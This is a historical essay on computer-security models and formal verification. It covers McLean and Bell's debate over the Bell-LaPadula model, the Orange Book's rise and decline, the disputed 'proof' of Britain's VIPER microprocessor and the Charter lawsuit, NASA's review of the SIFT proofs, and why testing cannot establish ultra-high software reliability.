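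Several people on the mailing list objected that the model had always implied more than its three rules. Some pointed to the "tranquility principle", which forbids changing the level of an object in use. McLean replied that the 1976 report does not mention the principle, and that one of the report's own operating rules, written for the Multics operating system, breaks it. Others thought the Multics rules were part of the definition. But Bell and LaPadula had presented them as one solution among many, and a solution can have features that the definition does not require. McLean noted that the point (3, 4) lies five units from the origin and its coordinates add up to 7, but the coordinates of other points at that distance need not add up to 7.

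Bell answered the next year. Bell (1988), in *Concerning "Modeling" of Computer Security*, compared the model to Newton's theory of gravitation, which nobody faults for leaving out the weak nuclear force. The model covered three aspects of security, and the 1976 report had acknowledged that there were others. A designer who wants a mass downgrade can represent it in the model, and one who does not can add a rule against it. The tranquility principle would do, and Bell pointed out that an earlier volume of the work had included it. In Bell's view a downgrade of this kind need not be insecure at all. (An archive that declassifies all its papers on a fixed date does something similar on purpose.)

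Bell was right about what a model is for, but he conceded in his reply the point that mattered to a buyer, which is that "secure" in the theorem means "has these three properties" and somebody else must decide whether they are enough. Bell wrote that using the everyday word for the defined notion was deliberate. The Orange Book went further than the theorem, stating that the *-property is sufficient to stop Trojan horses from compromising information. McLean cited System Z as proof that this is false.

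McLean also tried to fix the model by restricting its steps, so that a level could change only when no current access conflicted with the change. This rule excludes System Z, but McLean was not satisfied with it because a clearance could still rise whenever its holder had no files open. McLean suggested that there may be no single definition of security, and that each application may need its own.

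### Exceptions and leaks

People who built real systems had found other gaps. A program that manages printing must read top-secret files and also send unclassified ones to the printer, a combination the *-property forbids. Designers therefore exempted such programs as "trusted subjects", and had to argue separately for each program that it would not misuse its exemption.

Programs could also pass information through *covert channels*, which the model does not count as reading or writing. MacKenzie and Pottinger give the example of a file lock. A top-secret program and an uncleared program may both read the same unclassified file, and the system blocks writing to the file while anyone is reading it. The top-secret program opens the file to signal a 1 and leaves it closed to signal a 0. The uncleared program keeps trying to write and learns one bit from whether each attempt succeeds, though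 neither program has read up or written down. Other channels use timing, and seL4's developers list the same kind of gap among their assumptions today. Projects in the 1970s found that they could not remove all such channels from a shared machine, so they settled for making them slow.

Joseph Goguen and José Meseguer of SRI proposed a definition that covers many of these leaks. One group of users is "non-interfering" with another if nothing the first group does affects what the second can see. This is probably what a buyer means by secrecy, but critics complained that it ruled out even more kinds of useful behaviour than the old rules had.

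### Delays and missing buyers

SCOMP became the first A1 product in 1985. Blacker followed in 1991, and Schaefer also names GEMSOS. Steven Lipner, who had worked on secure systems at MITRE and then at the Digital Equipment Corporation (DEC), wrote a history of the scheme, *The Birth and Death of the Orange Book* (2015). His figures for 1984 to 1998 add up to 76 completed evaluations, including some of successive versions of the same product. Four were at A1, and 60 were at C2 or B1.

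SCOMP's original version sold fewer than 30 units and never broke even. Its verification tools were slow and could not handle a complicated specification, so the team did much of the analysis by hand. When Honeywell planned a successor, its marketing staff estimated that an A1 rating would enlarge the market by at most 5 percent compared with a B3 rating. The company gave up formal work and aimed for B3.

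DEC's security kernel for its VAX computers came closer to market than most such systems. DEC conceived it in 1981, had a prototype running by 1984, and began full field tests in late 1989. The development machine was kept in a locked cage inside a locked laboratory, with no connection to the company's network. By the time of the field tests, the VAX model it ran on was slow and expensive, customers were moving from time-sharing to workstations, and the kernel did not support Ethernet. Export controls would probably have blocked many foreign sales. Lipner, the manager responsible, cancelled the project in 1990 because it would have lost money.

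The kernel's developers were confident that it could have earned an A1 rating. But they never finished its formal top-level specification, which would have run to more than 12,000 lines, so the proof that distinguished A1 from B3 was incomplete too.

Schaefer puts much of the blame on the evaluators, most of whom were young and had never built such a system. Those who had written the Orange Book found that they disagreed about what its sentences meant. Each disputed phrase went through rounds of proposal and comment that could last from weeks to years, and the answers tended to add requirements, a tendency people called "criteria creep". Some vendors gave up because their hardware became obsolete while they waited. Schaefer had to press the centre's senior managers to end a stalemate over one A1 product.

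Many contracts demanded A1 where B1 would have been enough, and at least one asked for A2, a class that did not exist, so that the product would not become obsolete. Few of these demands led to purchases. One person quoted by MacKenzie and Pottinger remembered requests for proposals with strong security requirements that officials later waived or weakened. A procurement officer refused to let one early buyer require B2, because Multics was the only product with that rating and the requirement would be anticompetitive. Schaefer could not persuade the centre's own director, or most of its office chiefs, to use any commercial product on its list.

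The centre turned to a more modest goal under the slogan "C2 by '92". This raised the number of rated products, and Lipner credits the scheme with making vendors take basic access controls seriously. But he thinks it did more harm than good overall, because it drew researchers into formal models of rules that customers did not want. Schaefer still defends the idea of a few strict classes but regrets how the centre applied it. Lipner was the manager who cancelled an A1 product, and Schaefer helped draft the criteria, but they agree that too few people bought the resulting products.

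### The Common Criteria

Each Orange Book class specified both what a product did to protect data and how much evidence there was that it did so correctly. This was deliberate. Schell argued that a procurement officer could not compare technical designs but could follow a simple ranking. Critics abroad, especially in Britain, objected that the scale had no place for a product with simple functions and very strong evidence, although simple products are the easiest to prove correct. The VAX kernel, by contrast, had almost 50,000 executable statements. European governments wrote criteria that graded functions and evidence separately. The international Common Criteria, which replaced both the Orange Book and the European scheme in 1999, mostly took the European approach.

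The change allowed proofs about small products but made ratings harder to interpret. A high assurance level is meaningless to buyers unless they know which functions it covers and in what environment. Schaefer complained that the new system could produce a huge number of slightly different sets of requirements that even sophisticated customers would struggle to compare. MacKenzie and Pottinger quote an unnamed person behind the Orange Book who predicted that buyers would pick and choose and "get hurt real bad".

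Buyers could also overlook the conditions attached to a simple ranking. In the summer of 1996, Microsoft's Windows NT had a C2 rating, and the armed forces were using it more and more. The rating applied only to machines with no network connection and with their floppy disk drives disabled. It was easy to put "C2" in an advertisement or a purchase order, but harder to fit in these conditions.

Early Common Criteria evaluations were much like earlier evaluations, with thick design documents and frequent rulings on what the criteria meant. In the late 1990s independent researchers began publishing flaws in commercial software, and according to Lipner, evaluated products withstood attack no better than others. Few of those products probably had a formal proof, so this is evidence against evaluation by paperwork more than against verification. By 2005 some national schemes were openly questioning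 the process. The members eventually decided that examining designs in detail brought no benefit, and moved to narrow lists of security features with set tests for each.

In early 2014 the American scheme, successor to the centre that had awarded A1 ratings, announced that evaluating whole operating systems did not improve security enough to justify the cost, and that it would test specified features instead. An updated SCOMP was still on sale that year, the last of the high-assurance systems that the Orange Book was supposed to bring to market.

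## The VIPER chip and whether hardware can be proved correct, 1985–1991

While American vendors were pursuing the A1 rating, Britain's Ministry of Defence brought to market a "proved" microprocessor, VIPER ("verifiable integrated processor for enhanced reliability"). John Cullyer, John Kershaw and Clive Pygott designed it at the Royal Signals and Radar Establishment (RSRE), a ministry laboratory, for jobs in which a fault could kill people. *Formal Specification of the VIPER Microprocessor in HOL* (Pygott, 1990) gives as examples the arming of weapons, fly-by-wire controls in aircraft and the instruments of nuclear reactors.

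Cullyer (1985), in *Hardware integrity*, complained that manufacturers documented their instruction sets imprecisely and changed a popular processor's behaviour over the years they sold it. RSRE therefore wanted a new processor that was simple enough to prove "functionally correct". VIPER had few instructions and no interrupts, the signals devices use to break into a running program. It stopped on an unexpected arithmetic overflow, an illegal instruction or a memory that failed to respond in time, so that a backup could take over.

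Official interest in such proofs was growing. According to MacKenzie's *Knowing Machines*, an advisory council to the Cabinet Office suggested in 1986 that proof should eventually be mandatory for any system whose failure could cause more than ten deaths.

### What the sellers claimed

At the end of 1986 the designers wrote in a paper that they had used mathematical methods "to prove that the gate-level realisations conform to this top-level specification". Gates are the smallest logical parts of a chip, and the top-level specification defines what each instruction should do. MacKenzie notes that the designers also made clear in the paper that part of the proof was still under construction.

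Sellers and journalists left that out. In December 1987 Charter Technologies, a small English firm that was about to become the ministry's licensee, advertised "a formal specification and a proof that the chip conforms to it". Avra Cohn, the Cambridge University researcher who did the machine proofs, found the same wording on the registration form for a VIPER symposium at RSRE in September 1988. In *The Notion of Proof in Hardware Verification*, Cohn also quotes an article from the firm Cambridge Consultants stating that "the gate-level logic design has been proven to conform to this specification". *The fangs of the VIPER*, a commentary in Nature (MacKenzie, 1991), drew on similar coverage in The Times, New Scientist and several trade papers. The technical press announced a mathematical proof that VIPER had no design faults.

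### From instructions to gates

With the methods of the 1980s, nobody could prove directly that thousands of gates carry out an instruction set. The designers therefore planned a chain of proofs through four descriptions, each more detailed than the one before:

- Level A, the top-level specification, treats an instruction as a single step. It defines how the memory, the registers and two flags change when VIPER carries out the instruction.
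- Level B, the major-state machine, divides the instruction into phases, such as fetching it from memory and doing the arithmetic.
- Level C, the block model, describes the main components, such as the instruction decoder and the arithmetic unit, and the connections between them.
- Level D, the gate-level design, is detailed enough to control the equipment that makes the masks for producing chips.

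If each description agrees with the next, the gates do what level A requires. NASA commissioned Bishop Brock and Warren Hunt, of the Texas firm Computational Logic, to find out how much of the chain existed. Combined with Cohn's papers, the review by Brock and Hunt (1991), in *Report on the Formal Specification and Partial Verification of the VIPER Microprocessor*, gives this picture:

| Link | What people had done | Kind of evidence |
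| --- | --- | --- |
| A to B | Cullyer proved it by hand, but B contained errors; Cohn proved it again with B corrected | Machine proof |
| B to C | Nobody attempted a machine proof | None |
| A to C, skipping B | Cohn derived by machine what each instruction does in C; the designers compared the results with A by eye | Part machine proof, part informal argument |
| C to D | RSRE simulated the circuits with more than 6,000 input patterns | Testing |
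| D to the chip | Two manufacturers made prototypes by different processes, and people tested chips | Testing |

In *A proof of correctness of the Viper microprocessor*, Cohn (1987) reported the one finished machine proof. Cullyer's pencil-and-paper version had taken three weeks. The machine version, which spelled out every step in the HOL proof system, took six person-months and more than a million inferences. The machine proof exposed plain mistakes in level B. For example, when VIPER fetched an instruction, the check for illegal instructions tested the previous instruction instead of the new one.

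Cohn's million-inference proof did not check VIPER's arithmetic. Levels A and B contain the same formal expression for the arithmetic unit, so she never had to work out what it computes. The proof covers the order in which the processor carries out its steps, and it would hold even if the processor could not add. Cohn wrote that nobody could usefully call VIPER "verified" on that basis alone.

Level C introduced arithmetic and a new difficulty. RSRE had described the blocks in formulas but their connections in a drawing, and Cohn had to combine the two into a single formal description. She had to guess at some of it, using clues such as matching line names. In her first attempt she swapped two line names, then derived plausible-looking results from the faulty description. HOL could not detect the mistake because the deductions were valid. Cohn found it later, during an unsystematic inspection.

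By May 1988 Cohn had taken more than 7 million inference steps and knew what each instruction does in the block model, under certain assumptions. What remained was to prove that these results match level A. Her simplest example is addition. Let r and m be the two 32-bit numbers:

- In level A, VIPER copies the leading bit of each number into an extra 33rd place, adds, and keeps the last 32 bits of the sum.
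- In level C, it adds r and m as they stand and keeps the last 32 bits.

The copying adds either 0 or 2³² to each number, and keeping only the last 32 bits removes every multiple of 2³², so both methods give the remainder when r + m is divided by 2³². A person can see this quickly, but HOL would have needed a library of facts about bit strings that nobody had yet built. Other instructions were much less obvious, and finishing would have meant a lot more work for what Cohn called a "dwindling research interest". *Correctness properties of the Viper block model* (Cohn, 1988) describes the proof as "partially completed".

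Pygott had devised a method called "intelligent exhaustion" for the link to the gates. It aims to cover every possible input without simulating each one, by marking inputs that cannot affect the output as "unknown". An AND gate with 32 inputs, for instance, has about 4.3 billion input combinations, but 33 patterns cover them. One pattern sets every input to 1, which is the only case where the gate outputs 1. Each of the others sets a different input to 0 and leaves the rest unknown, because a single 0 makes the output 0.

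The method found errors in the first gate designs that, in Pygott's view, ordinary simulation would almost certainly have missed. It can amount to a proof only if someone shows that the patterns cover every case, and Brock and Hunt found that nobody had shown this for VIPER's 6,000 patterns. It also works badly for adders, because checking the carry from an n-bit adder takes on the order of 2ⁿ⁺² patterns, which is 64 for 4 bits and about 17 billion for 32. RSRE therefore checked the arithmetic unit in eight 4-bit slices and relied on ordinary engineering arguments for the logic that joins them.

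Finally, there were two versions of level C. RSRE ran its simulations on a version written in ELLA, a hardware description language, while Cohn reasoned about a version that RSRE had translated from ELLA by hand. Nobody could prove that the two versions agreed, because no formal theory connected their languages. A buyer who read that the gate-level design "has been proven" to meet the specification was relying on a partial proof, a visual comparison, a hand translation and a set of simulations.

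### Cohn's warning

Cohn began to worry about the marketing while she was still working on the block model, and the 1988 report includes a section on careless use of the word "verification". In her next paper, she argued that "proof" does not meaningfully apply to a physical chip or to its designers' intentions, and that people can only prove that one description agrees with another. She allowed that the claim that the chip conformed to its specification might just be loose wording. She was more critical of the Cambridge Consultants sentence. As far as she knew, nobody had done a formal proof at or near the gate level, so the sentence "could be called a false claim", depending on what "proven" means. She wrote that such statements "could have catastrophic results" if people took them to mean that the design could not fail.

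The errors in levels A and B unexpectedly supported the point, because none of them appeared in the chips. The manufacturers were already building VIPER when Cohn started on level B, and they seem to have worked from different documents. This was lucky for the product, but it made the proof's benefit to the chip harder to show, because correcting a mistake in a description does not improve a chip that never contained the mistake.

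Cohn, who disclaimed expertise in reliability, guessed that the correctness of an abstract design was still a minor part of what makes real systems reliable. In very hazardous applications, Cohn wrote, using a design verified only at a fairly abstract level did "not yet seem significantly safer than using any other design". Cohn was probably right about the two upper levels. Pygott's simulations are some evidence that the same kind of care helps more when applied closer to the gates.

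### The NASA review and Kershaw's reply

Brock and Hunt interviewed the designers and the Cambridge researchers in April 1989. They concluded that "VIPER has not been formally verified" and that RSRE's original methods could never have produced a complete proof. They also criticised the specification, and this criticism would have mattered even if the chain of proofs had been finished.

Level A leaves out resets, memory time-outs and errors forced from outside. Several of these are among the safety features that distinguished VIPER from other processors, so no proof against level A could show that they work. The designers knew about the omission but did not feel confident extending their method to cover events in time.

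The treatment of arithmetic had a subtler gap. VIPER sets an overflow flag by comparing two bits of a sum. The flag is supposed to be set exactly when the true sum is outside the range of a signed 32-bit integer. But level A defined the flag only by the two bits and never mentioned signed integers, so it gave a programmer no basis for proving that c = a + b whenever the flag is not set. A proof of the binary search program in an earlier section would run into this problem at the line that computes the midpoint. Pygott's 1990 edition of the specification has an annex on how the formal definition of overflow relates to the everyday one, so RSRE evidently thought the question worth answering.

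Computational Logic was a competitor of sorts, with its own verified processor, the FM8502, which Brock and Hunt presented as the better example throughout. A single logic covered everything in the FM8502 from the gates to a compiler, and a theorem prover had checked all the proofs. But nobody had yet translated its design into a commercial chip-design language, while VIPER already existed as a chip. The rivalry is a reason to read the comparison carefully, but there is little reason to doubt the findings. Cohn had independently reached much the same conclusion, and Cullyer, who had left RSRE by then, repeatedly wrote "agreed" in the margins of a draft.

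Kershaw, the project leader, replied in a foreword printed with the review, conceding that Cohn's proof was incomplete in several areas of arithmetic. He defended the change of language as an informal but technically easy step, made at "the point of least effort". He believed intelligent exhaustion was sound, and if anything too strict, but admitted that it depended "too much on human assiduity for comfort". RSRE had replaced it with a new analysis tool, NODEN, and in August 1989 used NODEN to recheck the gates of the latest version, VIPER 1A. The check confirmed the design except for the comparators that let two processors check each other, which had too many inputs for NODEN to handle. RSRE was also paying for a second, independent gate-level design in case the design software or the factory introduced faults.

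Most of this is a sensible account of how to build a reliable chip. Kershaw then added that, as "Fetzer and others have pointed out", strict mathematics does not justify claiming a proof of any physical device. That is true, but it doesn't answer the review. Brock and Hunt's complaint was that nobody had produced a complete proof connecting Levels A and D. Both levels are descriptions, so such a proof was possible in principle.

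RSRE itself became more careful in its wording. In June 1990 Pygott described the chain of proofs as "an attempt to show" that various implementations were correct.

### Charter against the ministry

By then several companies had money at stake. Computer Weekly reported on 5 July 1990 that VIPER's first commercial user, the Australian firm Teknis, was threatening legal action for misrepresentation (article passed on to a mailing list by Windley (1990), *VIPER info from COMP.RISKS*). Teknis was building a system to control railway signals and crossings, in a project worth 12 million Australian dollars. Marconi, which made prototype VIPER circuits, had asked the ministry for a meeting about "what could be guaranteed for Viper", but the ministry cancelled it. A ministry spokesman called the matter one of "interpretation of the words used".

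Charter was in a worse position, since it had built much of its business on VIPER tools. It said it first saw Cohn's report in mid-1989, about a year after RSRE received it. It sought informal redress for its losses, then approached members of parliament and the press, and in January 1991 sued the ministry in the High Court. It alleged, among other things, that the claim of proof was a misrepresentation. The ministry contested this vigorously in a defence that remained confidential. Charter went into liquidation before the case was heard, so no judge ruled on it.

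The case would not have been simple. Charter had printed the disputed claim in its own brochure, although that would matter less if it had relied on RSRE's word. Charter would probably also have had to show that the claim caused its losses, and VIPER had other problems attracting customers. Customers were reluctant to give up processors whose bugs they already knew, and many found VIPER too slow and simple. Government policy prevented the ministry from requiring its contractors to use the chip. According to MacKenzie, only one defence project had adopted it by the time of the lawsuit.

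On 23 May 1991, the defence minister Kenneth Carlisle told the MP Tam Dalyell that there was "debate among theoreticians" about how far VIPER was "proved" (Hansard, 1991). He said that it had been verified with the best available methods, that no errors had been found in the design, and that no safety-critical system under the ministry's control was using it. When Dalyell asked again in June about the ministry's dealings with Charter, Carlisle had nothing to add (Hansard, 1991).

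The statement about errors is fair if it refers to the finished chips. Nobody had found a bug in them, and few processors had been examined so closely. But simulation had revealed faults in the early gate designs, and Cohn had found faults in the written descriptions. Calling the rest a debate among theoreticians was more misleading, because Cullyer and Kershaw had both acknowledged gaps.

### What a court would have had to decide

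In 1987 MacKenzie, with Pelaez and Fleck, predicted that a court might soon have to decide what counts as a mathematical proof. MacKenzie expected such disputes once proofs acquired commercial value, because nineteenth-century mathematicians had rejected arguments that their eighteenth-century predecessors accepted. He thought the Charter case had come close to confirming the prediction.

Robert Boyer and J Moore, colleagues of Brock and Hunt, defined a formal proof as a finite sequence of formulas, each of which is an axiom or follows from earlier ones by a fixed mechanical rule. By this definition, only Cohn's A-to-B proof counted. After the litigation stopped, Martyn Thomas, who ran the software company Praxis, defended VIPER by rejecting the definition. He argued that if only formal proofs are proofs, most of mathematics is unproven. He thought the social processes that satisfy mathematicians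 were enough. This was close to the view of proof in the 1979 attack on program verification, but Thomas used it to defend a claim of proof.

MacKenzie later called the two ideas "formal proof" and "rigorous argument" and linked the first to the authority of logic and the second to that of mathematics. The distinction is useful, but VIPER did not meet even the looser standard of rigorous argument. A mathematician who divides a problem into cases has to show that no case is missing, and RSRE had not done that for its simulation patterns. No one had argued rigorously that the arithmetic unit was correct once its parts were joined. Cullyer's hand proof was the kind of argument Thomas had in mind, but it had turned out to be wrong. A judge could therefore perhaps have ruled on the advertisements without choosing between the two ideas of proof, by asking whether there was any complete argument,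 formal or not, from the instruction set to the gates.

The ministry published its interim Defence Standard 00-55 on safety-critical software on 5 April 1991, seven weeks before Carlisle's answer. The standard defined a formal proof much as Boyer and Moore did. It defined a rigorous argument as one at the level of a mathematical argument in a scientific journal, and called this "no substitute" for a formal proof. The ministry preferred formal proofs for the most critical software, with a procedure for granting exceptions. The standard did not apply to chips, but it is hard to see how the ministry could justify using a stricter meaning of proof when buying software than when selling a processor.

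MacKenzie also predicted a further round of lawsuits, over the rules of logic used in formal proofs. HOL, for example, uses the law of the excluded middle, which holds that every statement is either true or false, and some mathematicians reject it for infinite sets. MacKenzie knew of no one who had challenged a computer-system proof on such grounds. The VIPER dispute doesn't make such lawsuits seem more likely, because everyone involved could agree about the logic and still see that steps were missing.

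### Smith and Fetzer on proofs and machines

Some critics thought that even a complete proof would have established little about the real chip. In 1985 the philosopher and computer scientist Brian Cantwell Smith argued that a correctness proof relates a program to a model of the world, while the program acts in the real world. The proof does not show that the model fits. VIPER's level A, for example, assumes that nobody presses the reset button and that memory always responds, and a proof against it would have been valid under those assumptions.

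James Fetzer's argument concerned the machine. Fetzer's *Program verification* (1988), published in Communications of the ACM, held that the idea of verifying programs depends on an equivocation, the use of one word in two senses. The argument runs roughly as follows:

1. An algorithm is a logical structure, so people can prove things about it by deduction.
2. A program is a "causal model" of such a structure. Its purpose is to make a physical machine behave in a certain way.
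3. How a physical machine behaves is a question of cause and effect, which deduction alone cannot settle. Someone has to supply a premise about the machine, and that premise rests on observation.
4. A conclusion about the machine is therefore no more certain than the premise.

Fetzer concluded that verification "is not even a theoretical possibility" as a generally applicable and completely reliable way to guarantee a program's performance. The argument is valid, and it applies even more obviously to chips. Although Fetzer's article was about software, Kershaw agreed with its argument only for hardware and thought software was different.

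Both objections fit within Cohn's account of VIPER. Smith's mostly concerns the gap between level A and what people want from the chip, and Fetzer's concerns the gap between level D and the silicon. RSRE had tried to reduce this second gap by ordinary engineering, using two manufacturers and processors that check each other, and its staff never supposed that a proof would reduce it.

### The angry letter and the conditional answer

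Verification researchers were furious with Fetzer. In *Editorial Process Verification*, a collective letter to Communications of the ACM, they wrote that his article was "not a serious scientific analysis" and did not meet minimal standards of scholarship. They also blamed the journal for publishing it. Their first substantive objection was that Fetzer had misrepresented the goal of verification as an absolute guarantee of correctness. On their view, verifiers claim that a program meets its specification if the machine behaves as the model describes.

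Other replies also defended program verification. McCarthy (1989), in *The Very Idea of Program Verification*, pointed out that Alan Turing, in 1948, and John von Neumann had each shown how to prove a small program correct, using a method that Floyd later generalized. Ladkin (2019), in *Fetzer*, offers a refutation a few lines long, which starts from the definition of verification as comparing a program with a specification. If the specification is a statement that is always true, one step of logic proves that the program meets it, even when the program is running on a real machine, so verification is possible.

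Ladkin's argument works against anyone who says that verification is impossible. It doesn't refute Fetzer's narrower claim about guaranteeing performance, because the specification in Ladkin's example is a tautology, like the one Lipton once satisfied by accident, and meeting it guarantees nothing about how a system will perform. In an irritable online exchange, Fetzer insisted he had "consistently maintained" that program verification can exist as a branch of applied mathematics, and gave page references going back to the 1988 article. The two sides were therefore closer on the logic than their language suggests.

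They still disagreed about whether anybody claimed more than a conditional result, and VIPER is a good test case. Cohn's work fits the researchers' description, because her results about the block model hold only if nobody resets the machine while it is processing an instruction, the time-out counter is not already at its maximum, and no error is being signalled at the start. Cohn noted that a formal correctness statement shows such assumptions as the "if" part of an implication, but that people are likely to leave them out of informal summaries and advertising.

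The advertisements do not fit the letter-writers' account. In September 1988, the month Fetzer's article appeared, the registration form for RSRE's symposium mentioned "a proof that the chip conforms" to its specification. That claim is unconditional and is about a physical object. The letter-writers could reply that they spoke for researchers and not for salespeople, but the form was for an event at the laboratory that had designed the chip. Fetzer was attacking a claim that people were making, even if careful researchers were not.

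Yet Fetzer's argument does not count against the worst claim. The Cambridge Consultants sentence was about the gate-level design, which is a description, so by his reasoning it was the kind of claim that can be proved. It was also the sentence that Cohn said could be called false, and a reader could find the fault only by asking to see the proof. The four ways for a claim to fail in the first section all assume that someone has a proof or appears to have one, but VIPER's sellers announced a proof that nobody had finished.

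The conditional answer is also of little use to a buyer who never receives the conditions. Cohn had set them out in a public report in May 1988. Teknis began work with VIPER around the start of 1989, and 18 months later its business development manager told Computer Weekly that he was surprised by the "sudden rash of reports".

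## Proof in aircraft certification, from SIFT to machine learning

Charter and Teknis learned what was missing from VIPER's proof only after they had put money into the chip. NASA had handled an earlier case better. In July 1983 it invited outside researchers to examine a proof it had paid for. The proof was about SIFT (Software Implemented Fault Tolerance), an experimental flight computer.

NASA thought that future airliners might be too unstable for a crew to fly by hand if the computer failed, so it wanted the chance of a flight-control failure to be at most one in a billion for a 10-hour flight. SRI International's design for SIFT used five to eight identical processors. At least three of them ran each task and a majority vote decided the result, so one broken processor could not change it. Software managed the voting, detected processors that had failed permanently and made the others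 ignore them. A mistake in that software could make all the processors fail at once, and NASA gave SRI a contract to develop ways of proving the software correct.

SRI planned a chain of proofs like the one for VIPER, but ending in a Pascal program. The top-level specification stated that tasks receive correct inputs and produce correct results as long as enough processors work. Three lower levels added the copying and voting, then the schedule, then the conditions that must hold before and after each procedure in the program.

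### What SRI had reported and what it had proved

In a 1981 paper, Michael Melliar-Smith and Richard Schwartz of SRI promised a method to "demonstrate rigorously that the SIFT computer meets its reliability requirements". In a 1982 journal article, they described the proof as "completed all the way from the most abstract specification to the PASCAL program". They noted one exception, the part about dropping failed processors.

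NASA's *Peer Review of a Formal Verification/Design Proof Methodology* (1985) gives a different picture, much of it in SRI's own words:

| Part of the argument | State of the proof |
| --- | --- |
| The four levels of specification | Mostly proved by machine; SRI later found a further part missing |
| Pascal code | SRI proved sections of a cleaned-up version |
| Code for clock synchronisation, for agreeing on inputs and for dropping failed processors | Not verified |
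| Assembly code | Little progress |
| Compiler and processors | Assumed correct |
| Timing, and the probability of failure | Outside the project |

The verified Pascal "was not the code of the running SIFT". The program on the computer that NASA received was older than the lowest level of specification and used tricks that SRI had not formalised, such as an ordinary assignment statement that broadcast a value to every processor. SRI had also given up trying to prove anything about the failure rates in the reliability requirement.

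The panel agreed that SRI's claims were "strongly misleading", though it thought they more often left things out than stated falsehoods. Several members learned at the meeting that work they had believed finished did not exist.

SRI answered that the contract was meant to advance verification, not to prove SIFT. Its researchers had also found four design faults, all in how SIFT handled unusual failures, and even with hindsight they could not think of a test that would have exposed them. That is a useful result, and it fits Neumann's view that the quickest benefit comes from trying to prove a design. But it doesn't excuse the article's claim about SIFT itself. SRI's contract report, *Investigation, Development, and Evaluation of Performance Proving for Fault-tolerant Computers*, was more careful, claiming in its abstract only that the tools served "to verify in part" the SIFT computer.

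### How NASA set up the review

NASA invited about 20 researchers and system builders, choosing both known advocates and sceptics of verification. Richard De Millo, who had attacked program proofs with Richard Lipton four years earlier, hosted the meeting at Georgia Tech, and Donald Stanat of the University of North Carolina chaired it. Lipton also attended, as did Jon Bentley and Susan Gerhart, who had collected errors in published proofs.

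The organisers circulated a list of questions beforehand, which SRI was able to review, and the panel wrote a second list on the second day. Afterwards SRI answered every question in writing and the panel members commented. NASA printed the answers and comments together, without naming the commenters or requiring them to agree. One member called the work linking the design to the code "very impressive", while another thought that design proofs were worthless without code proofs.

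The panel was not fully independent, because NASA had paid for the work and one member, J Moore, had worked on the SIFT proofs. The meeting also lasted only two days, and the experts needed a day and a half to understand the top-level specification, which SRI had presented as the part simple enough for people to check by reading. They spent so much of the meeting establishing what SRI had done that they never properly discussed the role of proof in validating a whole system, which was the question NASA had brought them to answer. NASA published the results two years later.

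Even so, panel members showed that three of SRI's definitions of ordinary mathematical notions were inconsistent or wrong. When José Meseguer of SRI wrote out the method's mathematical basis to answer the panel, his colleagues realised that their proof was incomplete. The top-level specification put no limits on the schedule, so, read literally, it implied that SIFT could run all its tasks at the same time.

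They also found that the specifications refer to which processors are working, and that nothing in the formal method stops a program from using that information when it counts the votes. Such a program would be formally correct but would need hardware that nobody can build. It belongs with the useless programs in Gerhart and Yelowitz's table. SRI left the problem for future research.

### Why testing could not give the number

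Ricky Butler monitored the SIFT contract for NASA. Ten years after the review, Butler and Finelli (1993) explained why an engineer cannot establish such a system's reliability by testing alone, in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*.

Suppose that failures arrive at a constant rate of λ per hour. The chance of running for T hours without one is e^(−λT). To be 99% confident that λ is below 10⁻⁹, an engineer must test for so long that a system failing at exactly that rate would have had only a 1% chance of surviving:

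> e^(−T/10⁹) = 0.01, so T = 10⁹ × ln 100 ≈ 4.6 × 10⁹ hours

The test would take about 525,000 years on one computer, and a single failure would spoil the result. NASA's target was ten times stricter, because it allowed a failure probability of 10⁻⁹ over a whole 10-hour flight rather than per hour. Butler and Finelli calculated that a system that just met this target would run for an average of 10¹⁰ hours, or 1.14 million years, before failing. Testing 10,000 copies at once would reduce the wait to 114 years.

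The target of 10⁻⁹ failures per hour is reasonable. *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* (Littlewood and Strigini, 1993) points out that this rate gives roughly a 10% chance of at least one such failure in a fleet of 1,000 aircraft over 30 years. An airliner has many critical systems, so each of them needs a rate about this low.

Engineers had hoped for shortcuts, such as extrapolating from the way a program improves as people remove its bugs. Butler and Finelli fitted a trend to data from an experimental program and found that the program would reach NASA's target after 23 bugs were removed, but that finding the 23rd would take about 340,000 years.

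Engineers also hoped to make software more reliable by having separate teams write three versions of a program and letting the versions vote, as SIFT's processors did. If each version fails once in a million runs and the failures are independent, two or more fail together about 3 times in a trillion runs. At one run per second, the system then has about one chance in 100 million of failing in a given hour. Without independence, the chance could be anywhere from zero to about one in 100. Separate processors break for separate physical reasons, but programmers tend to make mistakes on the same difficult cases. John Knight and Nancy Leveson ran 27 versions of one program on a million inputs, and the versions failed together far more often than independence predicts. Testers also can't establish how often very reliable versions fail together, because if joint failures happen once in 10 million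 hours, a century of testing will probably not show any.

Faster testing helps only some systems. A controller that handles one input a day could be tested on a lifetime's inputs quickly, but flight controls handle ten or more a second. Computers have since made very long simulated tests practical. Littlewood and Strigini accept this in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* (2011), but note that the doubt is then about the test equipment and the method of deciding whether an output is right.

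### What a proof adds to the number

In 1993, Littlewood and Strigini did not accept that a proof would make the figure unnecessary when testing cannot produce it. A program without faults has a failure rate of zero, but a proof can contain an error. An engineer could in principle assign a probability to such an error, but discovering it would not show how often the program fails, which might be very rarely or very often. They expected better techniques to reduce this problem greatly, but thought the familiar gap between the formal description and the real product would remain. A bridge designer covers such uncertainty by adding strength, but software has no general equivalent.

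They thought that proofs might one day give "practically complete" assurance for small, well-understood problems, but in 1993 they believed no such problems existed yet. A good record with a method also gives only limited assurance. Starting from no prior opinion, after n successes in n projects, the chance that the next project succeeds is (n + 1)/(n + 2). After ten successes in ten projects, there is still a 1 in 12 chance that the eleventh fails.

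By 2011 Littlewood and Strigini had a more useful way to describe proof and careful development, as evidence about the chance that a program is *perfect*. "We are 99% sure that this program has no faults" is a different claim from "this program fails less than once in a billion hours", but standards tend not to distinguish the two. Estimating the chance that a program is perfect would require knowing how often a "proved" property later turns out to be false, and Littlewood and Strigini complained that nobody collects that information.

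### How certification absorbed proof

Civil regulators did not ask for a failure rate for software. The 10⁻⁹ requirement for airliners excluded software faults, and authorities instead accepted DO-178B, a standard published in 1992 by the American body RTCA and its European counterpart EUROCAE. It sorts software into five levels by the worst result of a failure, from A (catastrophic) to E (no effect), and sets objectives for each. At level A, for example, the applicant must trace the code to written requirements and show that tests exercise its decisions thoroughly. Meeting the objectives does not establish a failure rate. The later edition, DO-178C, offers no guidance on reliability models based on development data because they "did not provide results in which confidence can be placed", as quoted in *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*.

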